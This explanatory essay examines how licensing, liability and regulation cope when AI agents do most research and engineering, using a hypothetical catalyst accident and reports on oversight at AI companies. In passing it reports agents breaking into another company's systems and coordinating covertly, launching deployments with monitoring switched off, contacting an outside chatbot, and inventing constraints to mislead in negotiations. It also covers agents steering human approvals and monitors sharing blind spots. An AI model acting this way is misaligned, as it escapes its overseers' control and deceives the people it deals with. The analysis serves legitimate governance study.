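# Licensing, liability and regulation when AI systems do most research and engineering

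## Which rules depend on a person or firm that can be named?

Governments control dangerous technical work mainly through licensing, liability and continuing regulation. A company that makes pesticides needs permission to sell them, owes compensation if they injure someone, and must file reports and admit inspectors for as long as it trades. All three controls depend on a person or firm that owes a duty, such as a chemist, a plant manager or a company. The threat of a penalty for breaking that duty is supposed to make people careful.

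These rules took shape when people did the research and engineering. AI systems now do a growing part of it, and the companies that build the most capable systems aim to automate the building of their successors as well (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). AI systems could then produce designs, tests and even new AI systems that no human chose. How well existing law would cope depends on how many of its rules need an individual human being rather than just a company. A company is enough for most of them, but not for rules that require a personal qualification, and it may not be enough for rules that require somebody to have known or intended something.

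An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, with little or no human instruction between steps. These tools can, for example, send an email, execute a contract or run the code that operates a machine (Hadfield, 2026, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*). A legal person is a human being or an organisation that can hold duties, own property and be sued. Hadfield recounts that municipalities and voluntary organisations could own property and make contracts in their own right as early as the Roman Republic. Companies are legal persons today but AI agents are not, so a court that wants a remedy for what an agent did has to find the human being or organisation behind it.

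### Permission, payment and supervision

Licensing means getting permission before acting. The permission may cover a person, as with doctors and lawyers, or a product, a site or an activity. Registration is similar, but in its simplest form it only requires people to tell the state that they or their products exist. American law requires it for cars, pesticides, medical devices and securities offerings. Hadfield points out that the state can also punish professionals who break the rules by taking away their registration.

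Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court orders the responsible party to compensate the victim or, under criminal law, punishes that party. Accident victims usually sue for negligence and must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. Under strict liability, the defendant must compensate the victim however careful it was.

Continuing regulation applies after permission is granted and before any accident. It consists of standards to meet, reports to file and inspectors to let in. One example is the requirement that an AI developer run a risk-management system, a central feature of the EU's AI Act.

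### A catalyst that nobody designed

In a hypothetical case, a chemical company wants a cheaper catalyst for making a solvent. A research manager gives a group of AI agents a target cost and the reactor's specifications, then goes back to other work. Over eleven weeks, the agents read the literature, propose several thousand compounds, order reagents, run tests in a robotic laboratory and discard what fails. They also write the safety file for the best-performing compound. The plant manager reads a two-page summary and approves production. Four months later, at a customer's plant, the catalyst breaks down at a temperature the agents never tested, and the gas it gives off injures two workers. The logs contain one odd pressure reading, from test 311, which an agent had attributed to a faulty sensor.

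A regulator or court would have to do roughly the same things whichever instrument it used: name whoever owed the duty, determine when they should have made a decision, observe their conduct, attribute knowledge or fault to them, and apply a sanction that changes behaviour.

The duty-holder is easy to name. The company's name is on the drum, and to do business lawfully it had to register with the state, giving an address and a designated recipient for legal papers. Someone can therefore sue the company without finding out which person started the business. Difficulty arises when a rule requires a human being. If a qualified engineer must sign for the safety of the reactor, for instance, the company can employ one but cannot fill the role itself.

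It is harder to identify when a decision was made. Many duties apply when someone decides to approve a design, start training an AI system or release a product, because a warning or test is most useful just before such a decision. In the catalyst case, the formula emerged from thousands of small eliminations, none of which looks like an approval. People were involved twice, when the research manager set the goal and when the plant manager signed. A company can create its own decision points, for example by requiring a committee to review each new compound before it leaves the laboratory. Lawmakers can also tie a duty to an event such as the first shipment, which has a date whether or not anyone deliberated.

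Inspectors used to read notebooks and question the people who kept them. The company can offer a large number of records instead. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems leave logs and other intermediate outputs that can make their work easier to audit than the same work by humans. But it also notes that the results may be harder for people to understand, and that researchers who no longer do the work by hand may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot a mistake. An inspector at the chemical company could obtain every log and still find no employee able to explain why the agents dismissed test 311.

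Another obstacle is that much of the activity happens inside companies. Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI system in its own operations, often before any public release. Systems that automate AI research are used internally first, and Chan, Winter and colleagues find that current mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover this use or do not specify which measurements a company must report. A rule that applies only once a product reaches the market would not cover internal deployment.

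Attribution is the legal step that treats an act or a state of mind as belonging to a particular legal person. The law has established rules for attributing acts. For example, an employer is generally responsible for what employees do in the course of their work. Knowledge is harder to attribute, because a company's knowledge has ordinarily meant something that one or more of its people knew. If a human technician had seen the reading in test 311, a court could have asked whether the technician's knowledge counted as the company's. But an AI agent processed the reading, and no human read it. The company can still be at fault for having set up too few checks, because that depends on how a reasonable company would have organised the work and does not require anyone to have known about the reading. An offence that requires actual knowledge would be much harder to establish.

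An investigator cannot always trace a failure to a human error. Hadfield observes that when autopilot software fails, engineers can trace the failure to code that a human wrote, whereas training produces a model whose hundreds of billions of steps people cannot currently interpret. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the attorney Scherer (2016) describes a related problem with systems that keep learning after release. A court might treat what such a system had learned as a superseding cause, a later event that relieves the original wrongdoer of liability, and the victim might then have nobody to claim against.

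Sanctions such as prison and the loss of a professional licence work on individuals, who have their freedom and career to lose. A company can lose money, contracts and its permission to operate. A fine on the chemical company will affect the agents only through the people who set their instructions, their budget and the tests they must pass. The fine therefore works if those people answer to someone who would bear the loss, but it does little if the company is a shell with no assets.

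### Grading how much the AI does

Some parts of the catalyst project were more automated than others, so calling it "autonomous" would hide where people still took part. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a finer scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5. The AI company Anthropic uses the same grades for its own research and calls them AL0 to AL5.

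| Automation level | Label | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI helps now and then with lookups, ideas or polishing; the work itself does not change |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a human mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a human makes the choices and joins the pieces |
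| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a human supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

The grades apply to tasks. In the catalyst case, compound screening ran at AL5, while the project as a whole was nearer AL4 because one manager set the goal and another approved the result. The gap between those two grades matters more for the law than the rest of the scale, because AL4 by definition includes a human approval to which a duty can attach, while AL5 may include none. But work counts as AL4 whether the approval follows a week of checking or a glance at two pages. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective.

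Practice is approaching this boundary. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* aims to show the public how much of the company's research AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the figure for August 2026 was 26% at AL4, with no measured area at AL5.

### Three ways for the responsible party to go missing

People often say that with autonomous AI there is nobody to hold responsible. This can describe at least three situations, each of which needs a different remedy.

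In the most common case, the firm is known but no individual made the decision. The catalyst case comes close, and would fit fully if the plant manager's approval had also been left to an agent. A real example occurred in July 2026, when agents from a group of roughly 1,200 at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were supposed to be completing cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, but coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents were acting outside their intended scope, but they were known to be OpenAI's. Philosophers disagree over whether anyone is truly to blame for this sort of harm. A court can order the company to pay without finding blame in their sense, under a rule that depends only on what the company failed to do, or only on whether its agents caused the harm.

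The case is different when several firms share the work. Suppose the chemical company had rented its AI model from one supplier, the agent software from another and the robotic laboratory from a third, and the laboratory's software had smoothed out the odd reading before any agent received it. All four companies can be identified and sued, but each could plausibly blame the other three. Scherer notes that courts worked out long ago how to divide liability among the makers of a car's components. It is still difficult to prove which company was responsible, and this gets harder as the number of suppliers and the secrecy of their products increase.

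An agent may have no owner that anyone can find. Someone could start the catalyst agents on rented servers under a false name, pay in advance and disappear, while the agents go on selling formulas over the internet. Hadfield calls it glib to answer that the user who sent them off is responsible, because the people who deal with an agent may be unable to identify its user. Without a name, there is no one to serve with legal papers, so none of the later legal steps can happen.

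An agent that is out of control may still have an owner. Scherer distinguishes the loss of local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from the loss of general control, when nobody can. In either case, the responsible people may be easy to identify and sue, but the victims would lack a way to stop the system, and a judgment for damages does not provide one.

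### Scherer's dispersed researchers, and the companies that came instead

Scherer worried that regulators would be unable to identify the people responsible for an AI system even while it was being developed. Regulators could easily find out who was creating the great industrial risks of the twentieth century, and where, because industries such as nuclear power and mass-produced chemicals needed expensive plant and on-site staff. He called AI research, by contrast, discreet, because it needed little visible infrastructure; diffuse, because collaborators could live anywhere and belong to no common organisation; discrete, because people could build separate components at different times without coordinating; and opaque, because outsiders might be unable to see how the finished system worked.

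His example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. Volunteers had made more than 18,000 changes to it by April 2015. Nineteen of them came on a single day from nine accounts, some of which gave no location. Anyone could build the library into a product that its contributors had never heard of. A licensing authority would struggle to find the contributors before a product caused harm, and a court might think it unfair to blame them for it. Firms that found one country's rules intrusive could move the work to another.

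Scherer still saw some hope for regulation despite this. Large companies were already buying AI firms (Google paid $500 million for the British firm DeepMind in 2014), and if computing power proved crucial, governments and big corporations might for many years be the only ones able to build strong AI. He therefore proposed an agency to certify AI systems. Makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability, while those of uncertified systems would face strict liability. This scheme combines licensing with liability, and it depends on someone having a reason to apply for certification.

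The counter-argument about computing power has held up well. Hadfield reports that the most advanced models come largely from inside private companies and cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which puts them beyond the reach of academic researchers. A regulator can therefore usually identify who is training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and where. Opacity, one of Scherer's four problems, has become the more serious obstacle, because a regulator who can identify a company may still know very little about what happens inside it. Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements cover how these companies build their models, and outsiders cannot buy the whole system and take it apart as they could a car.

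The concentration is also only among the companies that train the models. The people who use them are as scattered as Scherer expected, and the chemical company in the catalyst case may never have trained one. Open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, spread the capability further. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that open models lagged the best closed ones by four months. If that gap persists, a capability that only a few easily named companies have will be available within months to users no regulator has listed.

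## How much do people still decide and check where AI does the research?

Most of what outsiders know about how much people still decide and check comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to their figures, AI agents do most of the hands-on research at both companies, and people read very few of the agents' logs but still make the biggest decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, treats the work, the checking and the decisions as separate things that a company can delegate at different speeds. The distinction matters in law. A court will rarely care whether a person typed the code, but a duty to supervise means little if nobody checks the work, and a duty tied to an approval means little if nobody really decides.

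### Agents do most of the work

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reported in June 2026 that Claude, the company's own AI system, had written more than 80% of the code newly merged in May. Merged code is code the company has accepted into its shared software. Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025 and had passed 90% by November 2026. The figure measures code rather than engineers, as State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* points out in correcting a widely shared post that had used it to claim that 80% of the company's engineers had "moved to agents". The figure also doesn't show who asked for the code or who checked it.

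Anthropic's grading of its research tasks comes closer to showing who was in charge. More than 90% of tasks were at AL3 or above. AL4 tasks made up 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February according to Pistillo and colleagues, or in March according to Chan and colleagues. No measured area had reached AL5, which leaves roughly two thirds of the work at AL3, where a human still makes the choices and joins the pieces together. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time that August.

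OpenAI measures how long its agents run, counting eight hours of continuous work by an agent as one agent workday, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) gave the September figure as 3.1 agent workdays for every eight hours of human labour. OpenAI's November report put the figure at 5.7, but accounts differ on what it is measured against. Pistillo and colleagues describe it as agent workdays per workday of human labour, while Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes it as agent workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the level in May. If Infobae is right and researchers work five days a week, the ratio to human workdays is about eight.

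Running time is also a poor measure of results, because an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that spends eight hours making a discovery. Success rates are more informative. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

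So more than half of the longer tasks still need a person at some point. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that the agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct. The headline ratios are therefore a bad guide to how many people the agents could replace. One researcher may run sixteen agents at once, as over 10% of OpenAI's researchers did by mid-October, and still have to step in to help most of them.

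The remaining human steps increasingly hold up the work. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic study from October 2026 which found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a fraction *h* of a job cannot go any faster, speeding up everything else can make the whole job at most 1/*h* times as fast. With *h* at 0.8, infinitely fast agents would make a session only 1.25 times as fast, whereas removing the wait would make it five times as fast. This calculation exaggerates the gain for a whole project, since a researcher running several agents will always keep some of them waiting, but it explains why companies have more incentive to drop human steps as the agents improve.

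The same arithmetic limits what extra code can achieve. If a researcher spends half their time on things other than coding, and research needs both kinds of work in fixed proportion, free and instant code could at most double their output. This point comes from a discussion of an essay by Kwa, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Kwa says some of his colleagues there disagree with his model.

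### Fifty transcripts a week

Engineers at these companies check code and results to see whether the work is good, and safety staff read agents' logs to see whether an agent did anything harmful or deceptive. Most of the published figures are about the safety checks.

At Anthropic, AI monitors go through transcripts, the logs of individual agent sessions, and flag those that look potentially harmful. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people read a small number of those that remain. Pistillo and colleagues calculated that number from figures in Anthropic's own reports.

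| Quantity | Figure per week | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged transcripts | about 100,000 | Anthropic |
| Flags per thousand transcripts | 1 to 2 | Anthropic |
| All transcripts | 50 to 100 million | 100,000 ÷ 0.002 and 100,000 ÷ 0.001 |
| Transcripts people read | about 50 | Anthropic |
| Share of flagged transcripts people read | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 | 50 ÷ 100,000 |
| Share of all transcripts people read | 0.00005% to 0.0001% | 50 ÷ 100 million and 50 ÷ 50 million |

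Anthropic has not published the total number of transcripts, so the figure of 50 to 100 million is an inference. It assumes that the flag rate and the weekly number of flags come from the same monitors over a similar period. The figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform, and people may read logs elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues also use a much looser ceiling of 0.01%, which is consistent with OpenAI's reporting from March 2026, which implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions went on to human review.

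Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, people read almost none of the logs. That alone does not show that the oversight is bad, because filters select the 50 transcripts rather than sampling them at random. Suppose ten sessions in a given week are dangerous. Human readers see all ten if the filters include them in the 50, but reading 500 transcripts instead may not help if the filters discard them. The quality of the human check therefore depends on the automated steps before it. Anthropic says that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human-review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

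Apollo Research has tested monitors at both companies by planting problems in real agent sessions and measuring how many the monitors missed, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who read what the monitors pass on. Monitors can share the blind spots of the agents they watch, particularly if both come from similar models. OpenAI monitors only "most" of the settings in which it deploys its frontier models, and some of its agents have launched deployments with the monitoring switched off.

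A serious incident could also produce more flags than the staff can read. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that generates 5,000 flags and conclude that clearing them could take years. At the ordinary rate of 50 a week, it would take 100 weeks, or nearly two years. This assumes that the staff can't read more than 50 a week and that a person must read every flag, and those assumptions may not hold. The staff could work faster in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues accept, or the company could bring in other employees. In an ordinary week only one flag in 2,000 reaches a person, so at that rate 5,000 extra flags would add two or three transcripts. The 100 weeks apply to an incident in which the company no longer trusts its filters and wants people to read everything. That is quite plausible if the agents have been interfering with the monitoring, which is also when waiting is most dangerous.

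Even when a person reviews an alert quickly, the agent may keep running for some time. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged within 15 minutes that an agent had found a way to contact an outside chatbot. A person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after the review began. Some monitors can block an action before it happens, but they usually block only that action, so the agent can keep looking for a way around the block.

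Engineers check far more of the code than the 0.0001% figure suggests. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which could hardly happen if people had stopped doing it. But they may not always read the code carefully. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Such an approval still puts a name and a date on record, and the company could cite it in a dispute as evidence of supervision.

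The unread flags create a separate legal problem. At Anthropic's rates, no person reads about 99,950 of the transcripts flagged each week. Most are probably false alarms, but if one turns out to describe the start of an accident, the company will have had a written warning in its files that no employee had seen. The chemical company in the catalyst case had the same problem with test 311.

### People still choose the direction and give permission

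Companies have delegated decisions less than any other part of AI research. Pistillo and colleagues divide these decisions into direction-setting and authorisation. Direction-setting means choosing which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorisation means approving steps that would be costly or hard to reverse, such as starting an expensive training run, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of agents. At Anthropic and OpenAI, senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still give these approvals. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* quotes OpenAI as saying, "People still set research priorities and judge results".

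OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had worked out some of the ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said Codex had supplied key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

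Answers like these depend on memory, and people may take credit for shared ideas. Even so, the answers changed in the expected direction between two models released about two months apart. One researcher told OpenAI that their own judgment about which ideas deserved attention was still better than the AI's, but that they were not at all sure this would last. Others complained that the agents lacked "research taste" and produced poor work that needed careful checking before anyone ran it at scale.

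A company-wide average can hide projects that have already gone further. In one at Anthropic, agents designed every experiment, and the company wrote that direction-setting was "the only meaningful role a human played". If every task in one line of research is at AL4, agents may be running all of it from a general request while the company still reports 26% overall.

So courts and regulators can still expect to find a human decision at the start of most AI research and another before release. Between the two, months of work may pass without a choice that anyone would recognise as an approval. The catalyst project followed this pattern, with one manager deciding at the start and one at the end.

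### Who decides when an agent writes the proposal?

The plant manager in that case had the right to refuse, but knew about the catalyst only what the agents had put into two pages. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described this problem in 1997, distinguishing formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. A chief executive who must approve every purchase has formal authority over which pump the company buys, but if the executive knows nothing about pumps, the engineer who understands them and recommends one has real authority.

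An executive can sensibly defer to an engineer who is competent and wants roughly what the company wants, since repeating the engineer's work would waste money. Deferring becomes dangerous when their aims differ and the executive cannot tell. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this idea to AI, explaining that a system that proposes the list of options and frames the trade-offs between them can gain real authority even though managers keep the right to sign. For example, an agent could get a particular catalyst approved by leaving the best alternatives out of the summary.

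Anthropic has published an experiment on whether people resist this sort of steering. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied how AI agents affect experts' judgment calls in research. They secretly assigned each agent an option to favour. Pistillo and colleagues report that people working with the agents chose that option 86% of the time.

The 86% figure is high, but its meaning depends on how often people would have chosen the same option without the agent, which Pistillo and colleagues do not report. With two equally good options, half of the participants would have picked the favoured one by chance, so the agents would have changed the choice in roughly a third of cases. With more options, the same figure would imply more influence. An experiment also cannot settle what a safety committee would do with weeks to deliberate, its own advisers and its reputation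 at stake. It does show that people can approve a decision that an agent controls, as one would expect from Aghion and Tirole's distinction.

Studies of older and simpler aids support the same conclusion. The Transmitter describes a test in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. In another experiment, researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted this, but most of the agents said they had relied on the property and their own judgment. A reviewer who sincerely reports deciding independently may therefore be mistaken.

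This is awkward for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the main provision on human oversight. It will require makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends.

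The plant manager could have had all these powers and still approved the catalyst. Article 14 focuses on what overseers are able to do, but someone who can reject a proposal may have no reason to. The warning about automation bias is sensible but may not achieve much, given how little the estate agents noticed about their own behaviour. A strict regulator could reply that oversight must be effective, and that a reviewer who approves nearly everything, including proposals with serious faults, doesn't meet that requirement. On that reading, a company would need evidence of how often its reviewers catch bad proposals. It is not yet clear whether courts will read the article that strictly.

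Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, would not apply to most of the research described here. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure, but not AI research or the search for new catalysts. As a model for other laws, Article 14 shows how much a duty of human oversight leaves out if it requires only that a person be present and have the power to object.

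Formal authority still has some value. A company that keeps the right to decide can change the agents' instructions, take away their tools or replace them, even if it has been approving their proposals without much thought. A court can also use the company's signature to identify whom to hold to account. But punishing a plant manager who signed would make other managers more careful only if they have the time and knowledge to reach a different conclusion from the agents.

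### What outside investigators found

Most of these figures come from companies with reasons to make their agents look capable and their controls sound. The fullest outside check so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

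METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. This doesn't mean that AI did 80% of the research. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributed about 0.8 of the extra 1, and people and computing power could still account for most of the original pace. Anthropic's staff told METR that research moves forward mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions. Human researchers remained in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, although METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

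METR's findings therefore count against both the idea that people have already left the process and the idea that little has changed. If the speed-up lets a company make two years of progress in one, its approval committees will probably face important decisions about twice as often. Unless the company adds people or postpones some decisions, the committees will have about half as much time for each one.

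Employees gave METR much higher estimates. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because individual gains do not add up to the same gain for a company. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to a staff survey, criticising its small sample and how it worded and presented its questions.

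The assessment has weaknesses too. Its index of progress relies on tasks with easily verified results, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved in general. Progress may also have been unusually slow in METR's comparison period. And Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR, which could see more than the public, judged that Anthropic's published risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating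 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Chan and colleagues describe an early trial in which an automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. One accepted paper does not show how often such a system succeeds. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, according to TechRadar, so someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether a plan is good.

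### Mathematics has a check that engineering lacks

The most striking example outside AI research comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. The company ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours, producing 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all.

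OpenAI had a computer verify the proof with a program that checks that each step follows from the ones before it, so nobody has to check the steps by hand. People must still make sure that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians meant, but that statement is far shorter than the proof. The agents could have followed thousands of bad ideas along the way without affecting the result.

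Software engineering offers only part of this protection. According to The Tribune, OpenAI credits its model GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to improve the software that serves its products to users, which cut serving costs by 20%. A company can measure that saving directly, but it cannot as easily tell whether the new code contains a security flaw that nobody has exploited yet. People probably still did much of the work, since agents completed only a quarter of OpenAI's tasks in this kind of programming without assistance.

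Very little comparable information exists about chemical, civil or aerospace engineering, and the AI companies' figures may not apply there. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it happens mostly on computers, has many clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best. Fields such as biology may have to rely on slower, noisier and more expensive evidence from the physical world. The agents in the catalyst case could screen thousands of compounds on their own, but a person or machine had to heat the best one to find out how it behaved at a higher temperature.

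## Is there ever truly no one responsible?

The catalyst accident may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm that someone should answer for even though no one meets the usual conditions for blame. Several legal scholars reply that there is no gap, because people made the earlier choices that led to the harm.

Holding whoever decided to delegate the work responsible is a good answer for almost every AI system in use today. It becomes weaker if AI systems also choose the objectives, training data and safeguards of their successors. The decision to delegate would still justify making a company pay, but it would justify blaming a person only in some cases. The threat of a penalty would also influence fewer of the choices that matter.

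### Matthias's argument from control

The term goes back to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, who wrote about machines that keep learning while in use. His argument has four steps:

1. People can justly blame someone for an outcome only if that person knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
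3. It is therefore unjust to blame the maker or the operator for such an act.
4. Society depends on these machines too heavily to give them up, so the cases will multiply.

With an ordinary machine, the first step clearly identifies who is responsible. The operating manual describes what the machine will do and so passes control from the maker to the operator. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. No manual can describe everything a machine will do if it rewrites its own rules. Matthias imagined a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The maker might prove that average waiting times will fall, but could not have predicted that delay. Nor could the maker remove all such errors, because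 the system learns by trial and error.

Matthias also rejected having an expert check every decision. His example was software that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, which is useful because no pathologist is available there.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the second step to the third. Carelessness has never required foreseeing the particular accident. A driver who reads a text message can't predict whom the car will hit, but is still to blame for hitting them. Matthias accepted in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling lifts without warning of their dangers. In another footnote, he dismissed statistical predictions because they offer no guarantee against errors. But people can be at fault for taking a risk even when harm isn't certain. The chemical company couldn't have foreseen the mistake in test 311, but it could have foreseen that agents would sometimes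 misread a sensor, and that a compound might behave differently at temperatures nobody had tested.

Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguished several responsibility gaps and classed Matthias's as a culpability gap, in which no human can legitimately be blamed. Other gaps concern whether anyone can explain what happened, and whether people recognise and carry out their duty to prevent harm. A company could close the culpability gap by accepting blame and still be unable to explain what its AI agents did.

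### Blame spread too thin, or heaped on one person

People may also escape blame when each of them had some control, but only a little. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this "problem of many hands" to computing in 1996. In the catalyst case, one employee set the target cost, another chose the sensor software, a third wrote the template for safety files and the plant manager approved production. Each may have acted reasonably on the information available, or been only slightly careless.

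Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* quotes Jordi Weinstock, an adviser at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, on tasks that an AI agent divides among thousands of subagents, so that no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. The subagents make it harder to work out which human contributions mattered, but they don't share the blame as human colleagues would.

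Blame can also fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers.

The plant manager who approved the catalyst is an obvious candidate for responsibility. The essay *The decision no one authored* distinguishes between tracing an outcome to a person and showing that the person exercised real judgment over it. A law that requires a human signature makes the outcome traceable but doesn't guarantee that the signatory exercised such judgment. If they didn't, the essay argues, holding them responsible amounts to scapegoating.

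Blaming the machine lets people avoid responsibility. Fortune (2026) argues that talk of agents "going rogue" is convenient for AI companies because the public may lose sight of the people who built the agents.

### Courts can manage without a guilty mind

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) trace much of the puzzle to the assumption that intention must exist inside a mind. Courts already infer people's intentions from their conduct, and they convict companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay separate three questions: what legal status an AI system has, who its conduct is attributed to, and how liability, regulation and insurance should govern its risks. A court could therefore attribute an AI system's conduct to a company without giving the system any rights or duties.

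They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose.

| Factor | What strengthens the case | In the catalyst case |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | A wide gap between people's instructions and what the system did | The manager gave a target cost and specifications; the agents chose the compounds and tests |
| Goal persistence | The system adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing its objective | The agents discarded thousands of compounds over eleven weeks |
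| Inducement of reliance | A design that predictably wins people's trust | The plant manager relied on a summary, though the designers may not have sought that trust |
| Opacity | Nobody can explain or reconstruct the behaviour | No employee can explain why the agents dismissed test 311 |
| Deployment context | High-risk work or vulnerable users | The work involved hazardous chemicals |

The law firm Jones Walker cautions in a summary on Mondaq that these factors are not yet part of any recognised legal test. Gervais and Nay themselves expect the same conduct to count as intentional in a claim for damages but perhaps not in a criminal trial.

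Gervais and Nay treat autonomy and opacity, which led Matthias to excuse the maker, as reasons for attribution. They disagree with him largely about fairness. Matthias thought it unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. Gervais and Nay argue that a company that gives an agent discretion accepts the risk of how the agent will use it, and usually knows more about the agent than the victim does. Both views can be right if Matthias is talking about who deserves blame and Gervais and Nay about who should bear the loss.

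Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments to see how far agents depart from their instructions. In the first, an agent had to build a piece of server software while files, permissions and settings failed. It sometimes gave up, but in fifty trials it never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated software licences a hundred times. They invented budget limits and cost constraints, although nobody had told them to mislead the other side. Gervais and Nay conclude that companies that deploy such agents can less plausibly claim they did not know this might happen.

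The settings were artificial. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. The results are stronger evidence that a negotiating agent may lie than that a laboratory agent may misread a sensor.

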